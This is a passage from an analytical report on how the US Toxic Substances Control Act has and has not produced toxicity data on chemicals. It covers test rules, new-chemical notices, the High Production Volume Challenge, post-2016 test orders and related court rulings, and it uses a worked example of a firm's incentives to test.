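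By 2005 EPA had issued test rules for 185 chemicals. Denison's figure for 2015, the year before Congress amended the Act, is "fewer than 300" of the original 62,000. The two counts are compatible. GAO lists about 60 more chemicals covered by negotiated testing agreements with companies, for a total of about 245, and another decade of rules and agreements could account for the rest, though Denison does not specify whether his figure includes agreements. On either count, EPA had required testing for less than half of one per cent of the chemicals on the market when it began. The pace had also slowed. If 161 chemicals were under testing requirements by 1990, EPA added at most about 84 in the next fifteen years.

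The agreements were quicker than rules. EPA began negotiating voluntary ones in 1979, but a federal court ruled in 1984 that it could not use them in place of rules for chemicals the committee had designated. In 1986 EPA replaced them with consent agreements that it believed it could enforce. EPA could sign these without making the findings on risk or exposure that a rule required, and testing usually began within a year, while a test rule took two to ten years to complete. But a company had to be willing to sign. Counting only rules understates what section 4 achieved, because it leaves out these agreements. It also leaves out about 250 other chemicals for which EPA formally decided not to require tests, in a number of cases because companies or others had already supplied the data it wanted.

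Rules were expensive as well as slow. EPA officials told GAO in 1994 that issuing one cost between $68,500 and $234,000, so the government could spend as much to require a set of screening tests as a company would spend to run them. Issuing a separate rule for each of the 2,800 high-volume chemicals would have cost EPA roughly $190 million to $655 million, although a single rule can cover several chemicals.

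In the worked example, the threat of a test rule would not persuade a firm to test. The firm earns 19.5 if it sells without testing and 16 if it tests. If it waits and EPA orders the test with probability *p*, it expects to earn 19.5 − 3.5*p*. This is never less than 16, because at worst the firm has to run the test it skipped. With *p* at 0.4 per cent, roughly EPA's record up to 2005, the firm expects to earn 19.49 by waiting. In practice waiting is even better for the firm, since it can sell the chemical during the years EPA spends writing the rule. Without an added penalty for waiting, section 4 could fill data gaps only through the orders EPA issued.

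### New chemicals and the premanufacture notice

Section 5 gave EPA a better opportunity because the agency could examine a new chemical before anyone sold it. A company had to send a premanufacture notice at least 90 days before it began production. The notice described the chemical's identity, intended uses, expected volume and likely exposure. Three EPA scientists, Auer, Nabholz and Baetcke (1990), explain that companies had to hand over any health and environmental information they already had, but did not have to run new tests.

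Most companies did not run toxicity tests on new chemicals before notifying EPA. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Information Content of Premanufacture Notices*, written for Congress in 1983, examined 740 notices. More than half of the notices for chemicals with consumer uses reported no toxicity data, and the other notices reported such data even less often. In 2005 GAO reported EPA's estimate that about 15 per cent of notices included health or safety test data. The two sources may have counted different kinds of data, so they do not show that testing declined. GAO attributed the low figure to the time and cost of testing, which companies had no incentive to take on.

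EPA filled the gaps by predicting toxicity from chemical structure. Its scientists looked for tested chemicals with similar molecules and used computer models to estimate how a new chemical would behave. They combined the prediction with the chemical's expected uses and exposure to decide whether it needed a full review. Only about a fifth of notices received one.

These predictions were useful, but their accuracy varied. In 1993 EPA and European regulators compared EPA's predictions with test data that companies had submitted in Europe. EPA's methods were good at identifying chemicals that break down slowly but poor at identifying those that break down readily, partly because the model was designed to measure something slightly different. A 2001 study by PPG Industries, a chemical company, found that the models predicted the toxicity of certain polymers to trout very accurately but were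 wrong about toxicity to algae in about a quarter of cases. Predictions of general health effects depended on finding a suitable related chemical that had been tested. EPA believed that its cautious assumptions produced more false alarms than missed hazards, but the evidence came from limited studies, and nobody had validated the models' overall accuracy for regulatory use.

Predicting toxicity also depended on test results, which TSCA seldom required companies to produce. Better models needed more of these results, including results for harmless chemicals. Still, a model that errs on the side of caution can give a company a reason to test, because a test that finds no harm may rebut a prediction of toxicity.

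Under section 5, EPA could restrict a chemical until data arrived if information was insufficient and the chemical either might pose an unreasonable risk or would involve substantial production and exposure. It could not use that section to order a company to produce the data. By 2005 it had issued orders restricting more than 1,200 chemicals, and some of the orders required tests once production reached a set volume. Companies had withdrawn notices for about 1,600 others, sometimes after EPA indicated that it was planning controls. *The Information Content of Premanufacture Notices* describes similar withdrawals in the programme's first years, and suggests that a company might do better to spend the testing money on developing another chemical. In the worked example, where the chemical earns 20, the firm would drop it if it earned less than about 2.2, because nine-tenths of that would not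 cover the cost of the test.

EPA imposed some kind of testing on only about 4 per cent of the notices it reviewed for new chemicals, or about 1,600 chemicals, according to Denison. This was several times the number of existing chemicals for which it required testing, though perhaps half of the 1,600 never went on sale. The information in a notice could also go out of date, because once EPA had finished its review, a company could usually make far more of the chemical, or sell it for other uses, without telling EPA. To prevent this, EPA had to issue a separate rule defining a "significant new use", which it had done for about 570 of 32,000 new chemicals.

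### Reporting bad news under section 8(e)

Section 8(e) required a company to notify EPA immediately of information that reasonably supported the conclusion that a chemical presented a substantial risk. It did not require the company to look for such information. Some companies did not report what they knew, and EPA later offered an amnesty for late reports.

The disclosure models of Matthews and Postlewaite and of Polinsky and Shavell suggest that requiring firms to report test results without requiring them to test can discourage testing. In the worked example, a firm that could keep a bad result secret would lose only the 2 it spent on the test. If it had to report the result and victims could use the report in court, it would withdraw a harmful chemical, and the advantage of not testing would rise to 3.5. The reporting duty still helps the public once a bad result exists, because the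 firm then takes the harmful chemical off the market.

Companies generally did not have to volunteer favorable safety findings about existing chemicals, although another part of section 8 let EPA demand copies of their safety studies by rule. Industry representatives told GAO that this power was adequate. EPA could collect the studies that companies already had and then order tests only where concerns remained, which would avoid paying twice for the same experiment. EPA officials objected that they would have to complete a rule to collect the studies, which could take years, before starting on another to require tests. Collecting existing studies also would not help with chemicals that had never been tested.

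## Measuring the gap and the voluntary programme to fill it

By 2005, nearly thirty years after TSCA became law, EPA had required tests on about 245 existing chemicals. The size of the remaining gap depends on how much companies and scientists already knew. Three surveys, published in 1984, 1997 and 1998, estimated the gap. They counted different things, so their percentages don't show how it changed over time. The later two prompted the High Production Volume Challenge, in which chemical companies volunteered to supply the missing data.

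### The 1984 survey

In 1980 the National Toxicology Program asked the National Research Council how much more testing was needed for the substances people encounter. The Council's committees combined lists of pesticides, cosmetic ingredients, drugs, food additives and industrial chemicals into 65,725 entries, about a fifth of them duplicates. They drew a stratified random sample of 675 and examined 100 of these in detail. According to the preface to the Council's *Toxicity Testing* (1984), the files on those 100 filled about two cubic metres and took thousands of hours of work over three years.

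The committees estimated that no toxicity information existed for 78 per cent of industrial chemicals made at a million pounds a year or more, 76 per cent of those made in smaller amounts, and 82 per cent of those whose production volume was unknown or secret. The share was 46 per cent for food additives, 38 per cent for pesticides and 25 per cent for drugs. *Generation of Toxicological Data on Chemicals* reprints the chart that compares these groups.

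The National Research Council's *Summary and Conclusions* attributes much of the difference to the tests the law had long required for drugs and pesticides, and also to the products' intended use. People swallow drugs on purpose, so a company might test them more thoroughly even if no law required it.

Comparing pesticides with cosmetics helps to separate the two explanations. People put cosmetics directly on their skin, but few come into contact with most pesticides on purpose. Yet the committees judged that existing data allowed a complete health hazard assessment for about 10 per cent of pesticides and only 2 per cent of cosmetic ingredients. This suggests that compulsion mattered, although the detailed review covered only 15 substances of each kind. The committees also could not see companies' private data, particularly on drugs, so the true contrast with industrial chemicals was probably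 sharper.

The same report also estimates that 82 per cent of drugs, 90 per cent of pesticides and essentially all industrial chemicals needed further testing for a complete hazard assessment. These much higher figures are easy to confuse with the earlier ones. A drug with several good studies and one missing test would count towards the 82 per cent, but not towards the 25 per cent with no information. The higher figures also rely on the detailed review of 100 substances, which the committees chose from those that already had a minimum of data.

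The committees thought that about 80 per cent of the existing single-dose studies were good enough not to need repeating, but only a third to a half of the long-term ones were.

### The surveys of 1997 and 1998

Thirteen years later, the Environmental Defense Fund looked at high production volume chemicals again in *Toxic Ignorance*. Roe and colleagues randomly sampled 100 that major environmental laws already covered and searched public databases for the six health tests in the OECD's screening battery, leaving out ecotoxicity and environmental fate. For 71 of them, the public record did not meet the battery's minimum requirements. With a sample of that size, the true share could be anywhere from about 62 to 80 per cent.

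The gaps were mostly in the longer and more expensive tests. More than 90 of the chemicals had been tested in some way for acute toxicity, but 53 had not been tested for reproductive toxicity and 63 had not been tested for cancer. Even among the 47 chemicals that factories reported releasing into the environment, about half lacked the battery of health tests.

The group asked Dow and DuPont to check its scores for 17 of their chemicals, and the companies agreed with the scores for 15. DuPont pointed to a published study that the search had missed. Dow had private studies of one chemical and thought they should count. Dow also argued that another of its chemicals didn't need its own tests, because toxicologists could judge it from similar, well-tested chemicals.

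Roe and colleagues saw no significant improvement since 1984, when 78 per cent of high-volume chemicals lacked minimal toxicity information. Their data cannot really show this, because they counted chemicals that lacked the full set of health tests, a stricter standard that makes the gap look larger. But they also sampled chemicals that regulators had already noticed, which are probably better studied than the rest, and that would make the gap look smaller.

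According to GAO, EPA's own 1998 survey examined readily available data on 2,863 high-volume chemicals, rather than a sample, and looked for six basic kinds of result, including environmental fate. It found all six for 7 per cent of the chemicals, some for 50 per cent and none for 43 per cent. That 7 per cent is well below the 29 per cent in the Environmental Defense Fund's sample, probably because EPA included chemicals that no regulator had singled out and also looked for environmental data.

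The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main trade group, also did a study and concluded that full screening data existed for 47 per cent of the chemicals. According to Applegate and Baer, others read the same results as showing that 91 per cent lacked a complete public set, which would leave 9 per cent with one, close to EPA's figure. Much of the difference was probably studies that companies had run but never published. If so, companies could fill a good part of the public gap by releasing them.

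### From letters to an agreement

In July 1997 Fred Krupp, the Environmental Defense Fund's executive director, wrote to the chief executives of the hundred largest US chemical manufacturers. He asked each to finish basic health tests on its high-volume chemicals by the start of 2000. Eighty replied, and most agreed that more testing was needed, but only eleven promised to do what he asked. Six expressly declined, saying that existing efforts were enough. In December the Fund listed both the eleven and the six in *USA Today*, according to its *Eleven Major Chemical Makers Agree to Health Tests; Some Refuse* (1997).

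The government joined in the following April, when Vice President Al Gore announced that EPA would seek basic data on widely used chemicals. On the same day, the trade association's board voted to raise the industry's testing from 25 chemicals a year to 100. The Environmental Defense Fund objected in *EDF Applauds Clinton Administration Initiative On Chemical Testing* that even at the faster pace, the testing would take almost two decades.

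On 9 October 1998 EPA, the Environmental Defense Fund and the trade associations for chemicals and petroleum announced the Challenge. The programme covered about 2,800 chemicals, and industry expected it to cost $500 million to $700 million. Companies had 13 months to volunteer their products. The Environmental Defense Fund announced that EPA would then order tests on any chemicals that had not been volunteered. All testing was to finish by 2004, and EPA was to make the data public by the end of 2005.

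A company that "sponsored" a chemical first collected the existing studies and compared them with the OECD battery. It then sent summaries of the studies to EPA, along with a test plan for filling the gaps. EPA posted these for 120 days of public comment so that outsiders could point out studies the sponsor had missed. Sponsors were asked not to start any tests during that time. The sponsor then did the remaining work and submitted a final data set. Companies could instead work through the OECD's international programme, where a member country reviewed a draft assessment and there was no public comment on a test plan.

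Many more companies joined than had accepted Krupp's invitation. In the first round, more than 190 companies made commitments covering over 1,100 chemicals, according to the Environmental Defense Fund's *Companies Volunteer Early to Fill Key Data Gaps on Over 1,100 Chemicals*. By 2003, more than 400 companies had sponsored about 2,200 chemicals.

The terms had also changed, so the threat of test rules may not explain all of the difference. Krupp had asked for results in less than two and a half years. The Challenge allowed six, let companies share the work in consortia, and accepted estimates in place of many tests. The companies' trade association had also helped design it. Publicity alone had produced firm promises from only about one company in nine, but it evidently got the industry to negotiate, since the association more than doubled its offer within a year of the letters.

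### What the sponsors delivered

Companies soon fell behind on their promises. In March 2003 the Environmental Defense Fund, by then called Environmental Defense, found that companies had yet to submit plans for nearly half of the sponsored chemicals, with less than a year to go. More than 60 companies and consortia were over a year behind. Environmental Defense's *Report Shows Renewed Effort Needed For Landmark Chemical Assessment Program To Succeed* (2003) names the worst performers, including one that had missed all ten of its commitments by more than a year.

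*High Hopes, Low Marks* (Denison, 2007) is the group's final account, written in July 2007, two and a half years after the deadline for final data. The table is based on its counts.

| Status of the chemicals on the original list | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor has submitted final data | 959 | 34% |
| Sponsor has made an initial submission only | 556 | 20% |
| Sponsor has submitted nothing | 384 | 14% |
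| No sponsor ("orphans") | 265 | 10% |
| Governments are sponsoring the chemical through the OECD | 193 | 7% |
| EPA has exempted or removed the chemical | 425 | 15% |
| Total | 2,782 | 100% |

Of the 2,164 chemicals left for industry to sponsor, 88 per cent had a sponsor, but only 44 per cent had final data. The 44 per cent figure is generous, because Denison counted a data set as final whenever the sponsor called it complete, and EPA had barely begun to check. Companies that reported directly to EPA had made initial submissions for 97 per cent of their chemicals, compared with 52 per cent for companies that went through the OECD. Denison acknowledges that the OECD sponsors had less control over timing, because a member country had to review their drafts first.

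He gave industry a B+ for sponsorship, an F for final submissions and a D overall. EPA got a C−, partly because it had fallen behind with its own reviews. These grades are the opinion of one organisation, which had helped to create the programme, but the counts behind them are harder to dispute.

EPA was more optimistic. Its web page *Basic Information* gives more than 2,200 sponsored chemicals in June 2007 and describes data collection as nearing its end. This total is consistent with Denison's count of 1,899, because companies had also sponsored 373 chemicals that were not on the original list. Most of these were not high-volume chemicals, and companies had included them because they belonged to the same chemical families as listed chemicals. But final data were missing for about half of the sponsored chemicals on the list, so data collection was not very close to complete.

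### Orphan chemicals and the test rules

EPA had promised to compel testing of any chemical that nobody sponsored. In December 2000 it proposed a test rule for 37 of them. The final rule, issued in March 2006, covered 17, and EPA later dropped one of those. That left 16 chemicals under a testing requirement, or 6 per cent of the 265 that still had no sponsor in 2007. EPA hoped to propose a second rule in 2008 for up to about 40 others, which would still leave more than 200 without a testing requirement.

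The number of orphan chemicals fell from about 500 in 2003 to just over 300 in GAO's 2005 report and 265 in 2007. The threat of test rules probably had little to do with this. The number of sponsored chemicals hardly changed over the same period, while EPA removed 327 chemicals from the programme over its lifetime because companies no longer made them in large enough amounts.

In August 2006 EPA also issued rules requiring manufacturers of 243 unsponsored chemicals, later cut to 208, to submit unpublished safety studies and figures on production and exposure. By early December it had processed 50 submissions of studies. The agency hoped the submissions would help it make the findings that section 4 required before it could order new tests.

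In the worked example, a firm expects to earn 19.5 if it doesn't test and 16 if it does. A 6 per cent chance of a test rule lowers the first figure only to about 19.3. Companies deciding in 1999 could not have known how few rules EPA would issue, and some may have taken the threat seriously. By 2003 or so, a company with an orphan chemical had seen EPA propose a single rule and fail to finish it.

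### Existing data and new tests

Most of what the sponsors offered was not new testing. EPA's analysis of the initial submissions, which Denison reports, shows where sponsors proposed to get each item in the battery:

- 20 to 25 per cent from published studies
- 30 to 35 per cent from unpublished studies
- 30 to 40 per cent from estimates, using computer models or results for similar chemicals
- less than 10 per cent from new tests

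The public gained from the release of the unpublished studies, which had already been paid for but were of little use to anyone outside the companies until the Challenge brought them out. The amount released is consistent with the trade association's survey, which had implied that companies held a good deal of unpublished data. EHS Today's *AIHce* reports that a lawyer for the association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, listed greater public access to research among the programme's effects.

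Sponsors placed about 80 per cent of their chemicals in categories, groups with similar structures in which test results for some members are used to estimate results for the rest. Dow had argued for this approach in 1997, and it saves money and animals, but the estimates are harder to judge than test results. Bishop, Manuppello and colleagues (2012), in *Animal Use and Lessons Learned in the U.S. High Production Volume Chemicals Challenge Program*, point out that the Challenge could have led to extensive animal testing, and a coalition of animal protection groups was among the few outsiders who regularly commented on test plans.

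But sponsors often applied the method too broadly. EPA or Environmental Defense disagreed with the reasons for nearly half of the categories they reviewed. At least one of them thought more testing was or might be necessary for 83 per cent of all the submissions they reviewed. Many sponsors revised their plans in response, so the final share of new tests was probably higher than in the initial proposals. But sponsors were volunteers, so they could ignore the comments, and EPA could not compel them to run tests.

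This pattern roughly matches the worked example. Testing costs the firm 3.5 in expected earnings, so the firm will test only if bad publicity would cost it more than that. If the firm can instead fill its file with old studies and estimates for 0.2, and these reveal no new danger, it expects to earn 19.3 instead of 19.5. The prospect of an embarrassing advertisement that would cost it 0.3 is then enough to make it take part. Signing up costs even less, which may be why companies were much better at sponsoring chemicals than at finishing the work.

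The Challenge still produced basic hazard data on more chemicals than any earlier EPA effort, and did so much faster. Sponsors called 959 data sets complete in under nine years, about four times the number of chemicals for which EPA had required tests since 1976. This comparison overstates the Challenge's achievement, because test rules required new experiments, while sponsors could submit data sets that contained none.

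The data also did not lead directly to safer use. GAO was unsure whether the programme would give EPA enough information to determine the chemicals' risks. In 2005 EPA had not yet adopted a method for choosing which chemicals to examine first, although its officials thought the programme successful enough to consider a similar one for chemicals made in smaller amounts.

The Challenge covered a fixed list of chemicals that companies had made in large volumes in 1990. Nearly 600 others had reached that level since the launch and were eligible for an industry-run follow-up programme. By 2007 companies had sponsored only 40 per cent of these, less than half the rate for the original list. REACH, which the European Union had adopted in 2006, would require many of the same data from any company that wanted to keep selling there.

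## Test orders and new-chemical decisions after the 2016 amendments

The *Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act* (2016) amended TSCA ten years after REACH but did not adopt the European rule. EPA still has to request each test, though the Act made this easier. The Act also changed what happens when EPA has too little information about a new chemical.

### Ordering tests without a finding of risk

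Before 2016, EPA could compel tests only by issuing a rule, and only after making a finding about the chemical's risk or exposure. Under the new section 4(a)(2), EPA may order companies to test a chemical without a rule or such a finding if it determines that the information is necessary for one of several tasks, including reviewing a notice for a new chemical, deciding whether an existing chemical deserves priority, and carrying out a risk evaluation.

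The risk evaluation has mattered most so far. The amended Act requires EPA to sort existing chemicals into high and low priority. EPA then has three years, extendable once by six months, to decide whether each high-priority chemical presents an unreasonable risk. The evaluation itself creates the need for data, so EPA can order a test on birds without any evidence that the chemical harms them. This removes the Catch-22 that Denison described, at least for chemicals EPA has chosen to evaluate.

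The older testing power remains in section 4(a)(1). EPA can now use it by order as well as by rule if a chemical may present an unreasonable risk. If EPA relies on large production and exposure, the Act still requires a rule. *TSCA Section 4 Test Orders*, a page on EPA's website, lists both findings as grounds for an order, which goes beyond the Act's wording. This matters because exposure is easier to show than risk for a chemical that nobody has tested.

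Congress attached conditions to the new power. Each order under section 4(a)(2) needs a statement of need, in which EPA has to explain:

- why it needs the information
- how it used the information already reasonably available
- why any test on vertebrate animals is justified
- why it chose an order over a rule or a consent agreement

EPA must also normally require testing in tiers, using screening tests or existing information to decide whether more tests are necessary. It can go straight to advanced tests only if what it already knows justifies them.

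EPA must consider existing toxicity data, computer models and automated laboratory screens before it requires a test on vertebrates. It also keeps a list of reliable methods that need no new animal tests. It added 13 methods to the list in June 2026, according to *TSCA Mid Year Update* (2026), a review by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond. Even a company that voluntarily tests on vertebrates for a TSCA submission must first try a listed alternative if there is one, although Congress provided no penalty for failing to do so.

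### Decisions on new chemicals

Under the 1976 Act, a company could start making a new chemical 90 days after notifying EPA unless the agency stepped in. Now it has to wait until EPA reaches one of three conclusions, none of which may take costs into account:

- The chemical presents an unreasonable risk, and EPA must restrict or ban it.
- EPA has too little information for a reasoned evaluation, or the chemical may present an unreasonable risk, or production and exposure will be substantial. EPA must then issue an order that protects against the risk.
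- The chemical is not likely to present an unreasonable risk, and the company may go ahead.

If EPA misses its deadline, it normally refunds the company's fee, but the company still has to wait for an answer.

Part of this change came from Congress replacing "and" with "or" in section 5(e). Insufficient information previously justified an order only in combination with possible risk or substantial exposure, but now it is enough on its own. Congress also changed "may issue a proposed order" to "shall issue an order".

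Such an order does not always make the company test. It may only limit how the company makes or uses the chemical, and the company can sell within those limits while it develops any data EPA wants. In the worked example, suppose EPA imposes restrictions that cost the firm *x* and would lift them after a clean test. The firm expects to earn 19.5 − *x* without testing and 16 with it, so it tests only if the restrictions cost more than 3.5. A requirement to provide gloves and a warning label would probably cost much less. If EPA instead barred all sales until it had the results, the firm would test, because it would expect to earn 16 by testing and nothing otherwise.

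An order binds only the company that sent the notice. EPA has to issue a significant new use rule to cover other manufacturers. The amended Act requires EPA to consider such a rule within 90 days of each order and publish its reasons if it decides against one. EPA's *Significant New Use Rules on Certain Chemical Substances (26-1)* (2026) proposes rules for a batch of new chemicals already subject to orders.

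Companies want the third conclusion, "not likely", but it can be challenged in court. In August 2026, two non-governmental organisations sued in the Ninth Circuit over EPA's approval of two new chemicals for making semiconductors (Bergeson, 2026, *NGOs Challenge EPA Approval of Two New Chemicals*).

### Why there is still no minimum data set

Neither change requires a company to run a fixed set of tests before it sells a chemical. A premanufacture notice still requires no new tests, and EPA may still use a prediction based on the chemical's structure to decide that harm is unlikely. In the worked example, a firm that expects a favourable prediction has no reason to test.

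In the first stage of reviewing existing chemicals, EPA may order tests to help it set a chemical's priority, but Congress expressly barred it from using those orders to create "a minimum information requirement of broader applicability", such as a standard battery of tests. The prohibition doesn't cover tests for risk evaluations or new-chemical reviews, but EPA must show in a separate statement of need that those tests are necessary. It would therefore struggle to demand the OECD screening battery from every manufacturer.

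A reasonable argument for this approach is that a uniform battery of tests would also cover chemicals that hardly anyone encounters and chemicals whose close relatives have already been tested. The drawback is that EPA must justify each request.

Congress did include a weaker rule for missing data. If EPA orders data to set a chemical's priority and still cannot justify calling it low-priority, it must designate the chemical as high-priority. A data gap therefore leads to closer study instead of an exemption. But the rule helps only once EPA has picked the chemical, and EPA picks very few. The Act required it to have at least 20 high-priority evaluations under way by the end of 2019 and to designate at least one more high-priority chemical whenever it finished an evaluation. At 20 chemicals every three years, EPA would need 420 years to evaluate the 2,800 in the High Production Volume Challenge.

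### The orders for 1,1,2-trichloroethane

Judge Henderson (2024), in *Vinyl Institute, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency*, describes in detail how EPA came to order tests on 1,1,2-trichloroethane, a colourless, sweet-smelling liquid that companies use to make other chemicals. EPA designated it and 19 other chemicals as high-priority in December 2019, and so had until June 2023 to finish evaluating it. In August 2020 EPA published a 119-page document setting out the scope of the evaluation, which would cover risks to plants, invertebrates and vertebrates as well as people.

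EPA then searched for existing data in the scientific literature, technical reports, dissertations, public comments, its own ecological database and earlier company submissions. Staff also used software to find seven chemicals with similar structures, whose test results might stand in for missing ones. The searches found short-term data for birds and soil invertebrates and long-term data for mammals and plants, but no long-term data for birds or soil invertebrates. Federal monitoring had found the chemical in groundwater, surface water, sediment and soil, where birds could come into contact with it.

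In January 2021 EPA ordered a long-term study of midges, whose larvae live in sediment, and measurements of workers' exposure through air and skin. In March 2022 it issued a second order for reproduction tests on earthworms and on bobwhite quail that eat the chemical in their feed. EPA put the cost of the quail test at $288,283, more than half the price of the whole screening battery.

Before EPA can send an order, according to the agency, it has to identify the companies that make or process the chemical, find a contact at each one, and deal with claims that a company's link to the chemical is a trade secret. EPA sent the second order to seven companies and later removed two of them. Recipients had 30 days to choose between running the tests and submitting existing studies or other information that might make the tests unnecessary, and they could ask for more time. Companies that receive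 a test order also owe EPA a fee.

The seven formed a consortium to share the cost of one set of tests and had the Vinyl Institute, a trade association, manage it. On 2 June 2022 the Vinyl Institute agreed to run both tests, although ten days earlier it had gone to court to challenge the one on quail. EPA's *List of Chemicals Subject to Section 4 Test Orders* shows no study received under either order, but the list may lag behind EPA's files.

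### *Vinyl Institute v. EPA*

The D.C. Circuit vacated the second order on 5 July 2024 and sent the matter back to EPA. The ruling was the first court opinion on the new power, according to Bloomberg Law's *Industry Wins First Case Fighting EPA's Chemical Test Authority* (2024). EPA lost mainly because it had left its reasons out of the order.

An order can stand only if substantial evidence supports it "in the record taken as a whole". The court applied the same strict version of that standard as in the 1988 case about EHA. EPA wanted to defend the order with spreadsheets and studies it had given to the Vinyl Institute only after the lawsuit began. Henderson held that these were not part of the record, because EPA may rely only on material it had made public when it issued the order.

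Without the private files, the order's reasoning had several gaps. EPA had mentioned long-term data on mammals without identifying the study or explaining why it could not use the data to predict effects on birds. An EPA official explained only later, in a declaration to the court, that birds and mammals differ too much in anatomy and physiology. EPA had also asserted that no alternative to animal testing would work. Its files showed that it had considered several computer tools, including one for predicting harm to aquatic species and another for cancer in humans, but the order did not discuss them. The estimate for the quail test was also in the private files. EPA had not considered anywhere whether laboratories had the staff and facilities to run the test.

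EPA won on several points that matter more for untested chemicals. The court accepted that an assessment of existing information can serve as the first tier, so EPA does not always have to order screening tests first. It also accepted speed as a sufficient reason to choose an order over a rule. Most importantly, it held that EPA did not have to show that birds were exposed to any particular level of the chemical. The "more-than-theoretical basis" the court required in 1988 applies only to the older power. However, one of the three judges did not join the parts on speed and exposure. A later court may also give those parts less weight because the order failed for other reasons.

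The court also refused to consider a consultant's report that the Vinyl Institute had commissioned for the lawsuit, because the companies could have sent it to EPA in response to the order. Sending EPA evidence can get a test cancelled. The agency dropped one of the tests it had ordered on the flame retardant triphenyl phosphate after a company sent it an adequate study.

EPA could fix most of these defects by publishing information it already had. But longer statements of need take more work, and the court did not rule until 27 months after EPA issued the order, a year after the risk evaluation was due.

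### Twenty-three orders in ten years

The table counts the orders on EPA's list by the year in which EPA first issued them.

| Year | Orders | Chemicals |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1 | Pigment Violet 29, a colouring for paints and plastics |
| 2021 | 9 | Seven chlorinated solvents and two flame retardants |
| 2022 | 9 | Eight of the same nine again, and one PFAS |
| 2023 | 2 | PFAS |
| 2024 | 2 | PFAS |
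| 2025 | 0 | None |
| 2026, to June | 0 | None |

The 23 orders cover only 15 chemicals. By 1990, fourteen years after the original Act, EPA had required testing of 161 chemicals, many of them through rules and consent agreements. Yet Congress had meant orders to be faster than either.

EPA's 2024 fees rule projected about 14 test orders a year for fiscal years 2024 to 2026, as the law firm Bergeson & Campbell notes. That is about 42 over the three years, but EPA had issued two by June 2026.

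The 18 orders on Pigment Violet 29, the solvents and the flame retardants all used section 4(a)(2), which lets EPA order tests without a finding of risk. None of them required a toxicity study in rats or mice. They covered solubility, effects on wildlife and plants, workers' exposure, absorption through skin, and emissions from consumer products. EPA (2021) said it had first reviewed the available data and wanted more information on environmental hazards and workers' exposure. So EPA has used this power to fill narrow gaps in the data on chemicals that scientists had already studied, and has hardly used it to get basic health data on unstudied ones.

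The five other orders, issued by EPA under section 4(a)(1), required more testing. They concern PFAS (per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances), a large family of fluorinated chemicals that persist in the environment. EPA divided PFAS into categories, 24 of them in the first phase, and planned to test representatives of each. EPA's *Order under Section 4 of the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)*, sent to 3M and Wacker for a chemical known as NMeFOSE, starts with tests of physical properties and may end with a combined study of repeated dosing and reproduction in rodents, depending on the earlier results. Five orders cannot cover 24 categories, and testing in tiers takes time. The October 2024 order allowed 390 days for a single first-tier test of how the chemical breaks down in water.

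Few results have appeared. EPA's list includes three studies of Pigment Violet 29 and one of triphenyl phosphate, and shows that EPA accepted existing information in place of some tests on the two flame retardants. It also shows that EPA rescinded its April 2022 orders for two of the solvents, trans-1,2-dichloroethylene and 1,2-dichloropropane. EPA did not release draft risk evaluations of these two solvents until October 2026 (Bergeson 2026, *EPA Releases Draft Risk Evaluations for trans-1,2-Dichloroethylene and 1,2-Dichloropropane*), although the final evaluations had been due in June 2023.

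The *Vinyl Institute* ruling probably did not stop the orders by itself, because EPA issued another one three months later. Beveridge & Diamond think EPA is unlikely to order tests on the five chemicals it designated as high-priority in December 2024 until it has collected companies' unpublished studies of them. EPA has postponed the deadline for submitting those studies to 2027. EPA needs to know what studies exist before it can write a statement of need, but waiting for them is the delay its officials warned GAO about.

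### Objections to the orders

Companies object to the cost of the tests and to how EPA justifies them. The Vinyl Institute argued in its *VI Main Brief* (2023) that birds' exposure to 1,1,2-trichloroethane was too low to warrant a test, and that EPA was shifting its own burden of proof by inviting companies to supply the missing information. The American Chemistry Council (2024) supported the challenge, and both organisations argued that speed alone could not justify using an order. They had a point, because an order will nearly always be faster than a rule, so speed explains little about any particular case. But the court was right that nothing in the Act rules out speed as a reason.

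The October 2024 order covered 6:2 fluorotelomer acrylate, a PFAS that companies use to make plastics and textiles. Bergeson & Campbell's commentary in the National Law Review, *EPA Issues Fifth Test Order for a PFAS*, expressed surprise at the order because ECHA had already published summaries of a robust set of data on the chemical. If those studies answer EPA's questions, repeating them would waste money and animals. The manufacturers could submit them in response to the order if they have access to the full reports. They challenged the order in court in Fluorotelomer Consortium's *Petition for Review* (2024).

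The same commentary puts the cost of ten PFAS orders a year at $1,571,000, or about $157,000 each. That would not pay for the animal studies, so it presumably covers only EPA's own work. If so, preparing an order costs EPA about as much as preparing a test rule did in 1994, not adjusted for inflation. EPA (2022) described developing orders as complex and time-consuming.

The Environmental Defense Fund defended EPA in the *Vinyl Institute* case. For people exposed to untested chemicals, the main problem with the orders is that there are so few of them. In the worked example, they do little to change a manufacturer's incentives. Nine of the 20 chemicals that EPA designated as high-priority in December 2019 received orders, so a firm with such a chemical might put the chance of an order at 0.45. It would then expect to earn 19.5 − 3.5 × 0.45, or about 17.9, by waiting, compared with 16 by testing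 at once. For a chemical that EPA has not designated, the chance of an order is close to zero.

### Fees and proposals in Congress

EPA relies partly on company fees to pay for this work, and its power to charge them was due to expire in June 2026. Beveridge & Diamond's *What to Expect Under TSCA in 2026* predicted that Congress would take up an extension along with measures to reduce the backlog of new-chemical notices. Congress extended the power only to 11 December 2026. House and Senate discussion drafts would make wider changes to TSCA, but any bill that does not pass before this Congress ends in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced in the next one.

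### The Fifth Circuit and methylene chloride

Test results protect people only if EPA can act on them, and the Fifth Circuit has twice made it harder for EPA to do so. In *Corrosion Proof Fittings* (1991), the court overturned most of EPA's asbestos ban, largely because EPA had not shown that a less burdensome rule would be inadequate. In 2016, Congress removed the "least burdensome" requirement and told EPA to ignore costs when deciding whether a risk is unreasonable.

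On 15 September 2026, in *East Fork Enterprises v. EPA*, the same court vacated a 2024 rule that banned most uses of methylene chloride, a common solvent. National Law Review's *TSCA Upheaval* summarizes the main rulings. EPA must judge the risk of each use separately, rather than the risk of the chemical as a whole. It must take protective equipment into account where the evidence shows that workers use it. It may not treat almost every risk as unreasonable, and it needs substantial evidence that a ban is necessary. The parties had until 14 December to ask the Supreme Court to hear the case.

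The court especially criticized EPA's use of the science. According to Mondaq's *Fifth Circuit Vacates EPA's TSCA Risk Management Rule For Methylene Chloride*, EPA based its short-term exposure limit of 16 parts per million on one study of twelve people and did not sufficiently explain why it had set other studies aside. The workplace safety regulator's short-term limit is 125 parts per million.

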